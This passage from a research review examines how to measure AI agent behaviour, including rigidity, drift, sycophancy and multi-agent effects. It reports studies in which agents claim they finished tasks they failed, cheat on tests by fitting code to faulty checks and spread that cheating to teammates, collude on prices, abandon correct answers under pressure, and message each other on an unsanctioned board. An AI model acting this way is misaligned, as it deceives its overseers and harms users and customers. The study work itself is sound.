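Ye also told the agents to follow a win-stay, lose-shift rule, reusing whatever had last worked and changing groups after a failure. On a scale where 1 means every call after every change went to the working tools, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models barely improved. The stronger models' gains mean that a low score doesn't show that an agent is unable to adapt. Calling several tools at once may also be sensible when calls use few resources.

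Other experiments have had mixed results on whether models are more rigid than people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that people kept pursuing goals that were no longer the best choice, and that GPT-5 did so even more. But in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), five models outscored people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players have to learn which decks of cards lose money over time. Training a model to imitate people doesn't guarantee that it will adapt as they do. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, responded weakly and erratically to a reversal.

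### Working for something nobody wants

A reversal changes which action gets the reward. *Outcome devaluation* makes the result of an action worthless without changing which action produces it. If the subject then stops taking the action, its behaviour depended on the value of the result. If it continues, it may be acting from habit.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. They had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour before one test, and on a different flavour before another. The lever produced nothing during either test, so the mice had to rely on what they already knew rather than getting the drink again and finding they didn't want it. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the drink they had been working for.

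The hard part of testing for habits is making sure that the reward has lost its value. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) questioned earlier experiments in which people seemed to press keys out of habit for food they were too full to enjoy, because some of them may have wanted to eat it later. In a new experiment with 107 students, one of the rewards changed from gaining money to losing it. Apparent habits became far less common, and they were more likely among students who had misunderstood the instructions. Three days of training produced no more apparent habits than one day did.

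Nobody appears to have run a full devaluation test on a language-model agent. Zhou and Ackerman came closest when they changed what a sponsor would fund if a model's essay won, and found no detectable difference in the quality of the essays. This doesn't show that the model was acting out of habit, because the user still wanted a good essay whatever the sponsor did.

To test the school's agent for habits, a researcher could have supplier B offer free pencils through one button and free erasers through another, at a time when the manager wants both. After either two or twenty orders, the manager tells the agent that the school has no more room for pencils. If the agent keeps claiming pencils as often as erasers, and does so more after twenty orders than after two, the behaviour looks like a habit. The researcher should also ask separate copies of the agent whether the school wants pencils,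 so that the question doesn't remind the agent being tested. If the copies don't know, the manager's message failed to devalue the pencils, and the test can't show whether the agent has a habit.

### When experience goes out of date

An agent may know exactly what the user wants and still repeat a method that has stopped working. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with small calendar, task-list and email services. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants under "attendees". The service then renamed this field "guests". It still accepted requests that used "attendees" but ignored the participants listed there.

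The final tasks were the same whether an agent had no earlier experience, experience of the current version, or experience of a different version. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience of the current version raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%.

Even with full documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26 to 49% of tasks, compared with 88 to 100% for beginners. In at most 6% of runs, experienced agents looked up the documentation before acting. In 347 of the 348 failures with full documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task, so a user would have had no warning.

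Agents' success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Outdated experience also lowered success when it was stored in a notes file or a saved script, but by 20 to 30 percentage points instead of 53. Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. Instructing them to check the saved result and correct any mistake raised success to 91% with full documentation and 69% without it, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

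Researchers should let agents acquire this experience themselves. When Xu and colleagues instead wrote the history of the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step too. They then succeeded 88% of the time with outdated experience, which would have hidden most of the problem.

An agent's memories can also affect decisions they have nothing to do with. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts about users' private lives, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then gave agents professional tasks. An agent might choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" checks before merging a product catalogue. Across eight models, such memories pushed 38 to 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral memories of similar length. The neutral memories separate the effect of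 what the agent remembers from the effect of having a memory at all. Dabas and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced large effects, so these rates do not estimate what happens in ordinary use.

### User pressure as feedback

A user who disputes an answer is also giving feedback. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a student is told that a university doesn't offer a subject and replies that it does. The right response depends on who is correct, so a test needs some cases where the user is right and some where the user is wrong.

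*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) proposes measuring sycophancy as a response to pressure. Each scenario has a calm version and versions in which the user disputes a correct answer, flatters the agent, expresses distress or seeks approval for a flawed plan. The score depends on whether the agent keeps its substantive answer, regardless of tone. The calm version provides the baseline, because an agent that often gives wrong answers without pressure may not be yielding to it.

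For example, the school's agent correctly works out that Supplier A's glue costs £40.95. In the calm version, the manager asks it to confirm the total. In each pressured version, she either insists that the total is below £40, praises the agent's judgement and says she is sure it agrees, or says she'll be in serious trouble if the order doesn't go through. The agent may reasonably become gentler when she is upset, but it should still give the total as £40.95. If it keeps the correct total in 96% of calm runs and 71% of runs where she objects, the objection has reduced position-holding by 25 percentage points.

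The number of objections also affects the result. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a *flip rate*, the share of ten scenarios in which a model abandons a correct answer during five increasingly insistent messages. A model with a 20% chance of abandoning its answer after each message will do so within five messages about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Flip rates from tests of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and a report should state after which message the model abandoned its answer.

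*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a recent test in which researchers from UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection, but the published results aren't broken down by model. Illingworth then held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using disagreement, false claims of expertise and invented evidence. Only one of the three gave way. These conversations are too few to rank the products, but they are a reason not to assume that every current model behaves alike.

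The same model can also look firm or compliant depending on what else happens in the session. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), several models almost never gave way when the whole test took place in one session, but gave way 75 to 100% of the time when its parts took place in separate sessions. A researcher who gives an agent a personality questionnaire and then tests it under pressure in the same conversation may be measuring the effect of the questionnaire.

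Training can make a model more compliant before any conversation starts. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that models trained to sound friendlier were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, even when it was wrong. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might treat it as an interesting possibility. Since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, developers should repeat the pressure test after changing a model's tone.

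### Consistency without sameness

Brennan and Cheong want to know whether an agent keeps its intended character in different situations. They describe character on five seven-point scales: collaborative to authoritative, safety to efficiency, exploratory to grounded, verbose to concise, and adaptive to consistent. Their fifteen standard prompts cover problem solving, emotional support, explaining concepts, ethical judgement, self-doubt, and decision making.

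A consistent agent can score differently in different situations, as long as its scores are similar each time a situation recurs. Brennan and Cheong rely on the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, who argued in 1995 that a stable personality is a pattern of if-then responses. For example, a warm person speaks differently to someone in mourning than to someone planning a holiday. Suppose an agent scores 2 for authority when giving emotional support and 5 when explaining a concept. The agent is consistent if new prompts for each task produce the same scores, but not if the two scores swap, even though the average would still be 3.5.

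To try out the framework, Brennan and Cheong built seventeen characters on the same model, with the same tools and memory, and changed only their written descriptions. A sceptical character and an earnest one sounded very different but gave nearly the same advice about a friend's weak novel. When a user complained about a colleague who took credit for their work, both recommended a calm conversation, but only the sceptic suggested collecting evidence before going to a manager. This is the kind of if-then difference one would expect from the sceptic's description. The comparison also shows that changing a character's voice may leave most of its advice the same.

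These case studies are preliminary. Each character answered each prompt once, within one long conversation, so chance or an earlier prompt could explain the differences. Brennan and Cheong have since started repeating the prompts in fresh sessions. The case studies also include no position-holding scores, so they illustrate the pressure test but don't show how well it works.

*AgentHabit* (2026) provides better evidence that agents have stable profiles. It measured 18 models on 23 axes while they did everyday tasks. The profiles distinguished the models and stayed stable across separate sets of tasks. Instructions changed some habits much more than others, and a model kept much of its profile even after further training on another model's trajectories.

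### Measuring drift

*Drift* is an unintended, systematic change in an agent's behaviour over a conversation, over repeated use or between versions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models leave their default character as helpful assistants. They asked three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the models' activations in those roles with their activations as ordinary assistants. The average difference gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, for measuring how assistant-like a model was at any moment.

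Simulated users then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved much further from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Triggers included emotional disclosures by vulnerable users and requests for the models to reflect on their own nature. All three models are now old, so newer ones may drift less or in different circumstances.

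A model that leaves the assistant character can play an angel as well as a demon, so leaving it isn't harmful in itself. But models further from the assistant end of the axis tended to give more harmful answers to the next question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When Lu and colleagues stopped the activations of two models from moving too far from that end, harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to evade safeguards fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks. This intervention is stronger evidence that the axis affects behaviour than the correlations are.

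A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. Some apparent drift may therefore occur because the conversation becomes more personal rather than longer. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give the agent the same test early and late in the conversation.

Suppose the school's manager works through a long list of orders with the agent, and a researcher suspects that the agent becomes less careful. In 25 conversations, the researcher copies the agent after turn 2 and after turn 40, gives both copies the same test, and scores them on Brennan and Cheong's axes. Testing copies keeps the questions out of the main conversation. These are the average scores in this made-up example:

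| Axis, from 1 to 7 | After turn 2 | After turn 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative to authoritative | 3.1 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Safety to efficiency | 2.4 | 3.6 | +1.2 |
| Exploratory to grounded | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| Verbose to concise | 4.2 | 4.6 | +0.4 |
| Adaptive to consistent | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

To measure run-to-run variation, the researcher also tests two copies from turn 2 in each conversation. Suppose the differences between these pairs have a standard deviation of 1.0 on every axis. A change of 1.2 in a single conversation would then be unremarkable, because chance would produce one at least that large about 23% of the time. For the average of 25 conversations, the standard deviation due to chance is only 1.0 / √25 = 0.2.

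Testing five axes gives five chances of a false alarm, so the researcher might use a limit of 2.58 × 0.2, or about 0.5, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. Only the move towards efficiency exceeds this limit. The agent also became slightly more concise, but that could be chance.

Even a clear change isn't necessarily drift. If the manager kept saying she was in a hurry, the agent may have been right to check less. The researcher should repeat the test with conversations of the same length in which nobody mentions time.

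An agent can also drift from its assigned goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents managing investments one goal, such as low emissions, and exposed them to a competing one, such as profit. The researchers measured the agents' actions and classified the goals the agents stated. The two measures generally agreed, but in one setting agents that had drifted almost always described a mixture of both goals. A test that counted only complete abandonment of the original goal would have missed this drift.

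An agent sometimes changes before anyone uses it. Brennan and Cheong moved a research assistant with six specified characters to new development software, and found that three unplanned characters had replaced three of the original ones. An AI tool in the new software had apparently generated the replacements. Developers should therefore check that they have deployed the agent they designed, as well as testing how it behaves.

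### Feedback loops

Feedback can also make an agent's behaviour steadily more harmful, because each action changes the feedback that shapes the next. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter can see how its earlier posts performed. It makes its posts more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. This happens without retraining, entirely through the text the agent reads, so a test of a single post would miss it.

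For agents that run for long periods and judge their own progress, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes starting each cycle with figures from the outside world. If those have stayed flat for too long, the system rejects cycles that produce only more analysis. This prevents the agent from counting its own reports as success, but it wouldn't have solved the problem on Twitter, where the engagement was real. Researchers also have to track harmful side effects alongside the figure the agent is trying to improve.

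For the school's agent, the figure might be the discount it gets from suppliers, and the side effect might be false claims in its emails. In one group of runs, scripted clerks give larger discounts when the agent makes false claims about rivals. In a control group, the clerks give discounts of the same average size at random. In both groups, the agent keeps its notes across twenty orders. If false claims rise from 2% to 15% of emails in the first group and stay near 2% in the control group, the link between lying and discounts is causing the increase. If they rise equally in both, the cause is something else, such as the notes getting longer.

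## Measuring behaviour among other agents

In that experiment, the scripted clerks never learned from one another, and the school's agent never interacted with another agent, though it might outside the laboratory. Suppose forty schools use copies of the same purchasing agent, and the copies share a file of tips. A researcher tests one copy alone and finds false claims about rivals in 2% of its emails. One copy writes in the file, "Mentioned a rival's free delivery, got free delivery", and the other thirty-nine read it before their next order. The test never included such a message, so the 2% could be badly wrong for the forty, even if it is right for an agent working alone.

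In the notation for policies, each agent's history h now includes the other agents' actions. The researcher has to measure both how one agent responds to the others and what happens when they all respond to one another.

### How agents settle on a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the naming game, which researchers had already run with people. Each population usually had 24 copies of one language model. A computer repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and results from its last five encounters. Its instructions didn't mention a wider population, so it had no reason to aim for general agreement.

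The agents still reached general agreement. At first, pairs rarely chose the same letter and several letters were about equally popular, but one letter then quickly became dominant. Three of the four models reached a shared convention by about round 15, and the oldest took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others, which would not happen if the process were neutral. Individual preference was part of the reason. Given the whole alphabet, a lone agent nearly always picked A, and so did the population. But when the only options were Q and M, populations of all four models still favoured one letter, even though lone agents of each model showed no detectable preference.

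The figures for Llama 3.1 show where this *collective bias* came from. An agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time. After a match it almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. These responses nearly cancelled out, so its second choice was M 48.7% of the time. The imbalance appeared at the third choice. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, the third choice was M 56% of the time. M then appeared in more of the successful encounters, so agents repeated it and its lead grew. Testing only the first choice would have missed this bias, because it lay in how agents responded to failing with both letters.

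Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding a *committed minority* of agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%. Conventions that a population tended to reach by itself were harder to overturn, and one of Llama 3.1's weaker conventions collapsed without any committed agents. All four models are now old, and the wide range suggests that no single threshold will apply to their successors.

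### Groups that hold on to an unpopular position

A group can also stay with an option that its members would not choose from an even start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of agents pairs of opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one agent learned what all the others supported and stated its own position. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described nearly all the answers:

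P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that the agent supports opinion A. The group's position, m, runs from −1 (everyone supports B) to +1 (everyone supports A). β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, h measures the agent's own leaning towards A, and tanh is a standard S-shaped function.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, the agent supports A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 6%. A large group that starts there will settle at about 96% support for B, although the same agents would move towards A from an even start. If h is 0.3, the agent supports A 77% of the time in an even group, which is enough to move the group towards A from any starting point.

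In simulations that began with 95% of agents on the less favoured side, the formula correctly separated the opinions that got stuck from those that recovered. More than 60% of the pairs could get stuck with Gemma 3 27B, and 30% with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues call these states misaligned, meaning only that the group ends up opposite to its usual leaning, which may or may not be harmful. They also warn that a small number of stubborn agents can tip a group permanently, but in their main example it took 35 to tip 50 ordinary agents.

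### How cheating spreads

The agents gave up nothing by writing letters or giving opinions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) studied conduct that broke an explicit rule. Its 17 preregistered experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

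The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, in which a correct program always fails one faulty test. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Each submission in the record usually had the label "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

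Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teammates were working on the same problem, and some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat.

For a causal estimate, Vaid planted the records. In most of these experiments, every condition had the same 14 problems, with six agents on each. The agents were fresh sessions of a fixed model, and nothing about them could affect which record they got, so a difference between conditions is good evidence of the record's effect. One experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats:

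| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate was already far above 7% when it saw no cheat, probably because a sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got this sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them.

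Other experiments changed only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Rejection was also a weak defence. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission, and they can learn a working method from the code.

Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted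 cheat and 32% of the time if the first agent had started with an empty record.

### How many new cheats each cheat causes

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Vaid varied whether an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, and whether the honest agents posted warnings.

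Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the whole gap of 42 percentage points is due to the neighbour, and each cheating agent has four contacts, then

new cheats per cheat = 4 × (0.44 − 0.02) = 1.68

or about 1.7. A figure above 1 means that cheating grows from round to round, and below 1 it dies out. With the same gap, the break-even point is about 2.4 contacts.

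The calculation assumes that contacts would otherwise behave like the agents without a cheating neighbour, that no two cheaters share a contact, and that everyone responds equally. The first assumption is doubtful because Vaid did not assign agents to have cheating neighbours. Once cheating has started, an agent's neighbour may be cheating because it copied that agent, and the 42 points would then include influence in the wrong direction. The causal comparison is between networks with and without warnings. On the first of two problems, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds with warnings, and 30% without them.

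In the networks without warnings, cheating spread more slowly than the formula predicts. With six neighbours, the formula gives 2.5 new cheats per cheat, but the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, which is growth of only about 1.4 times per round. Even the initial 11% is too high to come from the planted cheater, whose six neighbours made up at most about 3% of the agents Vaid was observing, so some agents must have started cheating for other reasons. One may be seeing honest teammates fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment.

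None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The rate of spread is therefore specific to the task, model and network, and 1.7 would be a poor estimate for agents buying glue.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Agents can harm outsiders without breaking any instruction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They could see each other's past prices but had no other contact, and they were instructed to maximise long-run profit. Neither was told that its rival was a computer.

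Under the experiment's demand formula, if each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither firm can increase its profit for the period by changing its price alone, and each earns about 22 per period. If both charge 1.92, as a monopolist owning both firms would, each earns about 34. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41, and the rival earns 20. High prices therefore last only if each firm expects to lose more later from a price cut than it gains at first.

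Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4, 21 times for each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. The set with a reminder not to undermine profitability led to profits close to a monopolist's, while the set mentioning that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices. A manager choosing between these sentences would probably not expect the choice to affect what customers pay. The main finding also held with GPT-5.2 in early 2026.

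To test whether an agent's written plans affected its prices, Fish and colleagues reset completed runs to an earlier period and replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the plans alone because it shows that the text influenced the action. Asking a model about collusion can't replace this test. ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

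"Collusion" here means that agents reach prices above the competitive level, though nobody designed them to do so. It doesn't imply that the agents made an agreement or that a court would find one.

The prices AI agents set also depend on which other agents are in the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two agents told to value long-term profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one aimed only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Rules affect prices as well. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices somewhat, a penalty based on expected damages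 brought them close to the competitive level, and adding a seller had the strongest effect.

### Randomising whole groups

Randomly assigning individual agents to conditions works only if one agent's treatment doesn't affect another agent's result. Among interacting agents it often does, and statisticians call this effect *interference*.

Suppose forty schools' agents compete for thirty boxes of glue, and each school needs one box. Normally 75% of them succeed. A researcher tells twenty randomly chosen agents to order early. All twenty get glue, and the other twenty compete for the ten remaining boxes, so the success rates are 100% and 50%. The difference of 50 percentage points measures the advantage of ordering early when half of one's rivals don't. It isn't the effect of giving all forty agents the instruction, because there would still be only thirty boxes and 75% would succeed, as before.

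To answer that question, the researcher has to randomise whole markets, giving the instruction to all the agents in some and to none in others. Adding markets where half the agents get it would show how much of the benefit comes at other schools' expense. The markets must also be separate, so two that draw on the same warehouse should be counted as one.

The drawback is that the number of groups now limits the precision of the result. Vaid's 12 networks contained 2,292 agents besides the planted ones, or 191 per network. If the correlation between agents in the same network were only 0.05, the design effect used for repeated runs would be 1 + 190 × 0.05 = 10.5, and the 2,292 agents would provide about as much information as 218 independent ones. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in those where neighbours were linked to each other. Vaid acknowledges that,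 with so few networks, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Identical copies cause a related problem because their mistakes tend to coincide. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) examines how interaction adds to this dependence. Han and colleagues point out that mathematical models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat AI agents as independent, although agents with the same owner may act together.

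Researchers also cannot assume that agents are isolated just because someone intended them to be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Restoring the notes file before each run may therefore not be enough to keep runs independent.

### What would count as a society of agents

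Two pricing agents and a network of 256 programmers are both groups, but they have little else in common. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose four conditions that a group must meet to be a society:

| Condition | Meaning | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against those of others | A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one program |
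| Rules and governance | The agents share rules about what they may do and what follows from a violation | Agents that meet on the open internet with no common way to settle disputes |
| Autonomy | The agents themselves make most of the decisions | Trading programs that carry out a fixed strategy |
| Scale and complexity | Many agents influence one another over a long time | Two or three agents negotiating a price |

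A thousand agents that each try to maximise their own profit meet the condition of having individual objectives, because objectives can be individual without being different. Size alone isn't enough to meet the last condition, since a chatbot may serve a billion people without its conversations ever affecting one another.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to study four classes of behaviour in societies of AI agents. Economic behaviour includes how other agents' reviews influence a purchase. Behaviour under conflicts of interest includes how agents compete for scarce appointments, or what they do when a user's goal conflicts with a platform's rules. Unsafe and unethical behaviour includes deception and collusion. System-level behaviour is the combined result of the agents' separate actions, such as when agents in a prediction market copy the earliest guesses and drown out better information.

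They argue that no existing system fully meets all four conditions. The naming game has autonomous agents, but they are nearly identical and choose between very few conventions. Experimental markets give agents competing objectives, but often have only two sellers and a fixed procedure. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but one can't tell from its public posts how much of the activity comes from the agents' own decisions and how much from people telling them what to write.

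The conditions have no numerical thresholds, and Lee and colleagues accept that researchers still need to turn them into quantities that an experiment can vary. Until then, the conditions are more useful for describing an experiment than for deciding whether its agents form a society. Two sellers that keep prices high cost their customers money whether or not they form a society, but a researcher who wants to apply that result to a marketplace with thousands of sellers should be able to list what would be different there.

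### From small groups to large ones

Some evidence suggests that outcomes in small groups don't reliably predict outcomes in larger ones. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Someone who had tested only two and three sellers would have predicted that prices keep rising as more sellers join.

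*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used the naming game with pairs of words. A lone Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

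Running 10,000 language models through thousands of encounters would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated large populations using probabilities measured from the model. With two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so the researchers could record the model's probability of choosing each word after every one. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

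This shortcut is the best reason to think that small experiments can tell us about large deployments. The prediction, like De Marzo and colleagues' formula, is based on how a single agent responds to each situation that others might create. The final percentages from a small group don't show those responses. The method has so far worked for copies of one model choosing between two options. An agent that reads long emails and keeps notes has far too many possible histories to record, and a real market would mix different models, instructions and owners.

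For the forty school agents, a researcher could measure how often a single copy makes a false claim after reading zero, one or several tips that recommend it. The researcher could use those rates to predict the behaviour of groups of five, ten and twenty agents that share a file, then test the predictions on several groups of each size. If the predictions hold, a prediction for forty deserves some trust. If they fail at ten, the researcher will have to run all forty together.

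## Finding where a behaviour comes from

Suppose the school's agent starts buying through an online marketplace, where sellers can pay to have their products promoted. In 60% of orders it picks a sponsored item although a cheaper equivalent is on the same page. The company that sells the agent could rewrite the agent's instructions, change the scaffold or replace the model. These remedies differ greatly in cost, and the wrong one may not change the behaviour. *Source attribution* means working out whether a behaviour comes from the underlying model or from the role, aims, partners and rules around it.

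Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026, when users of its programming agent, Claude Code, complained for about two months that its work had got worse. The causes were three changes to the software around the models, which "themselves were not to blame" (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions. In April, an instruction to write less made the code worse. Each change reached different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Developers who accessed the same models directly did not have these problems. Anthropic fixed all three faults by 20 April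 without retraining the models.

### Two layers

Zhang and colleagues define agent behaviour as context-sensitive, goal-directed action and divide its possible sources into two layers. The *foundational computational layer* determines what an agent can do, and the *behavioural modulation layer* shapes how it uses that ability in a particular setting. The examples in this table are invented for the school's agent.

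| Layer | Component | Possible source of a bad purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Architecture and training | The model can't plan an order across several suppliers |
| Foundational | Memory | It loses track of the budget in a long session |
| Foundational | Perception and attention | It notices a large picture and misses the small print |
| Foundational | Representation | It links "best seller" with quality, whatever the evidence |
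| Modulating | Role | Its instructions call it the marketplace's assistant |
| Modulating | Resources | It can open only the first page of results |
| Modulating | Objectives | Its developer rewards it for finishing quickly |
| Modulating | Interaction | It follows tips from other schools' agents |
| Modulating | Constraints | The scaffold blocks most of the cheaper sellers |
| Modulating | Governance | The marketplace lets sellers hide that they have paid |

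Their diagnostic rule is that a pattern of behaviour probably comes from the foundational layer if it persists when roles, prompts and rules change, and from the modulating layer if it shifts with them.

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) had three models pick ten posts out of 100 from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit, and varied only the sentence that described what to look for. The models favoured polarising posts under almost every instruction, including "Rank these posts" and a request for informative ones. They tolerated or preferred toxic posts when asked for engaging content, but avoided them when asked for informative content. Because the preference for polarising posts persisted across almost all the prompts, it counts as foundational, and a better prompt would probably not remove it. A developer who wants fewer toxic posts can start with the prompt.

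### Crossing two models with two roles

A researcher can turn the rule into an experiment by running two models in two roles, in all four combinations. The standing instructions call the agent "the marketplace's shopping assistant" in one role and "the school's buyer" in the other. The orders, web pages, tools and scaffold stay the same. If the scaffold varied, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues, the experiment would compare whole agent systems and not models.

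Here are three results the researcher might get, as the share of orders in which the agent picks the sponsored item:

| Pattern | Model A, marketplace's assistant | Model A, school's buyer | Model B, marketplace's assistant | Model B, school's buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model matters | 60% | 58% | 20% | 18% |
| The role matters | 60% | 15% | 58% | 17% |
| Model and role interact | 60% | 15% | 60% | 58% |

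If the behaviour comes mainly from the model, the company should retrain model A or switch to model B, since rewriting the role gains only two points. If it comes mainly from the role, the company should make the agent the school's buyer, since switching models would waste money.

If the model and the role interact, the behaviour depends on the combination of the two. The buyer role curbs sponsored purchases with model A but not with model B. A company that wrote the role for model A and later switched to model B to save money would see the sponsored purchases return, even with the same instructions. To avoid this, it would need to keep model A, find instructions that model B responds to, or train model B to respond to its role.

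The size of the interaction is the difference between the two models' responses to the role:

interaction = (A as assistant − A as buyer) − (B as assistant − B as buyer)

This gives (60 − 58) − (20 − 18) = 0 points where the model matters, (60 − 15) − (58 − 17) = 4 where the role matters, and (60 − 15) − (60 − 58) = 43 where they interact. With 400 independent runs in each combination, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points, so the 4-point result could easily be due to chance. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many runs per combination as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two.

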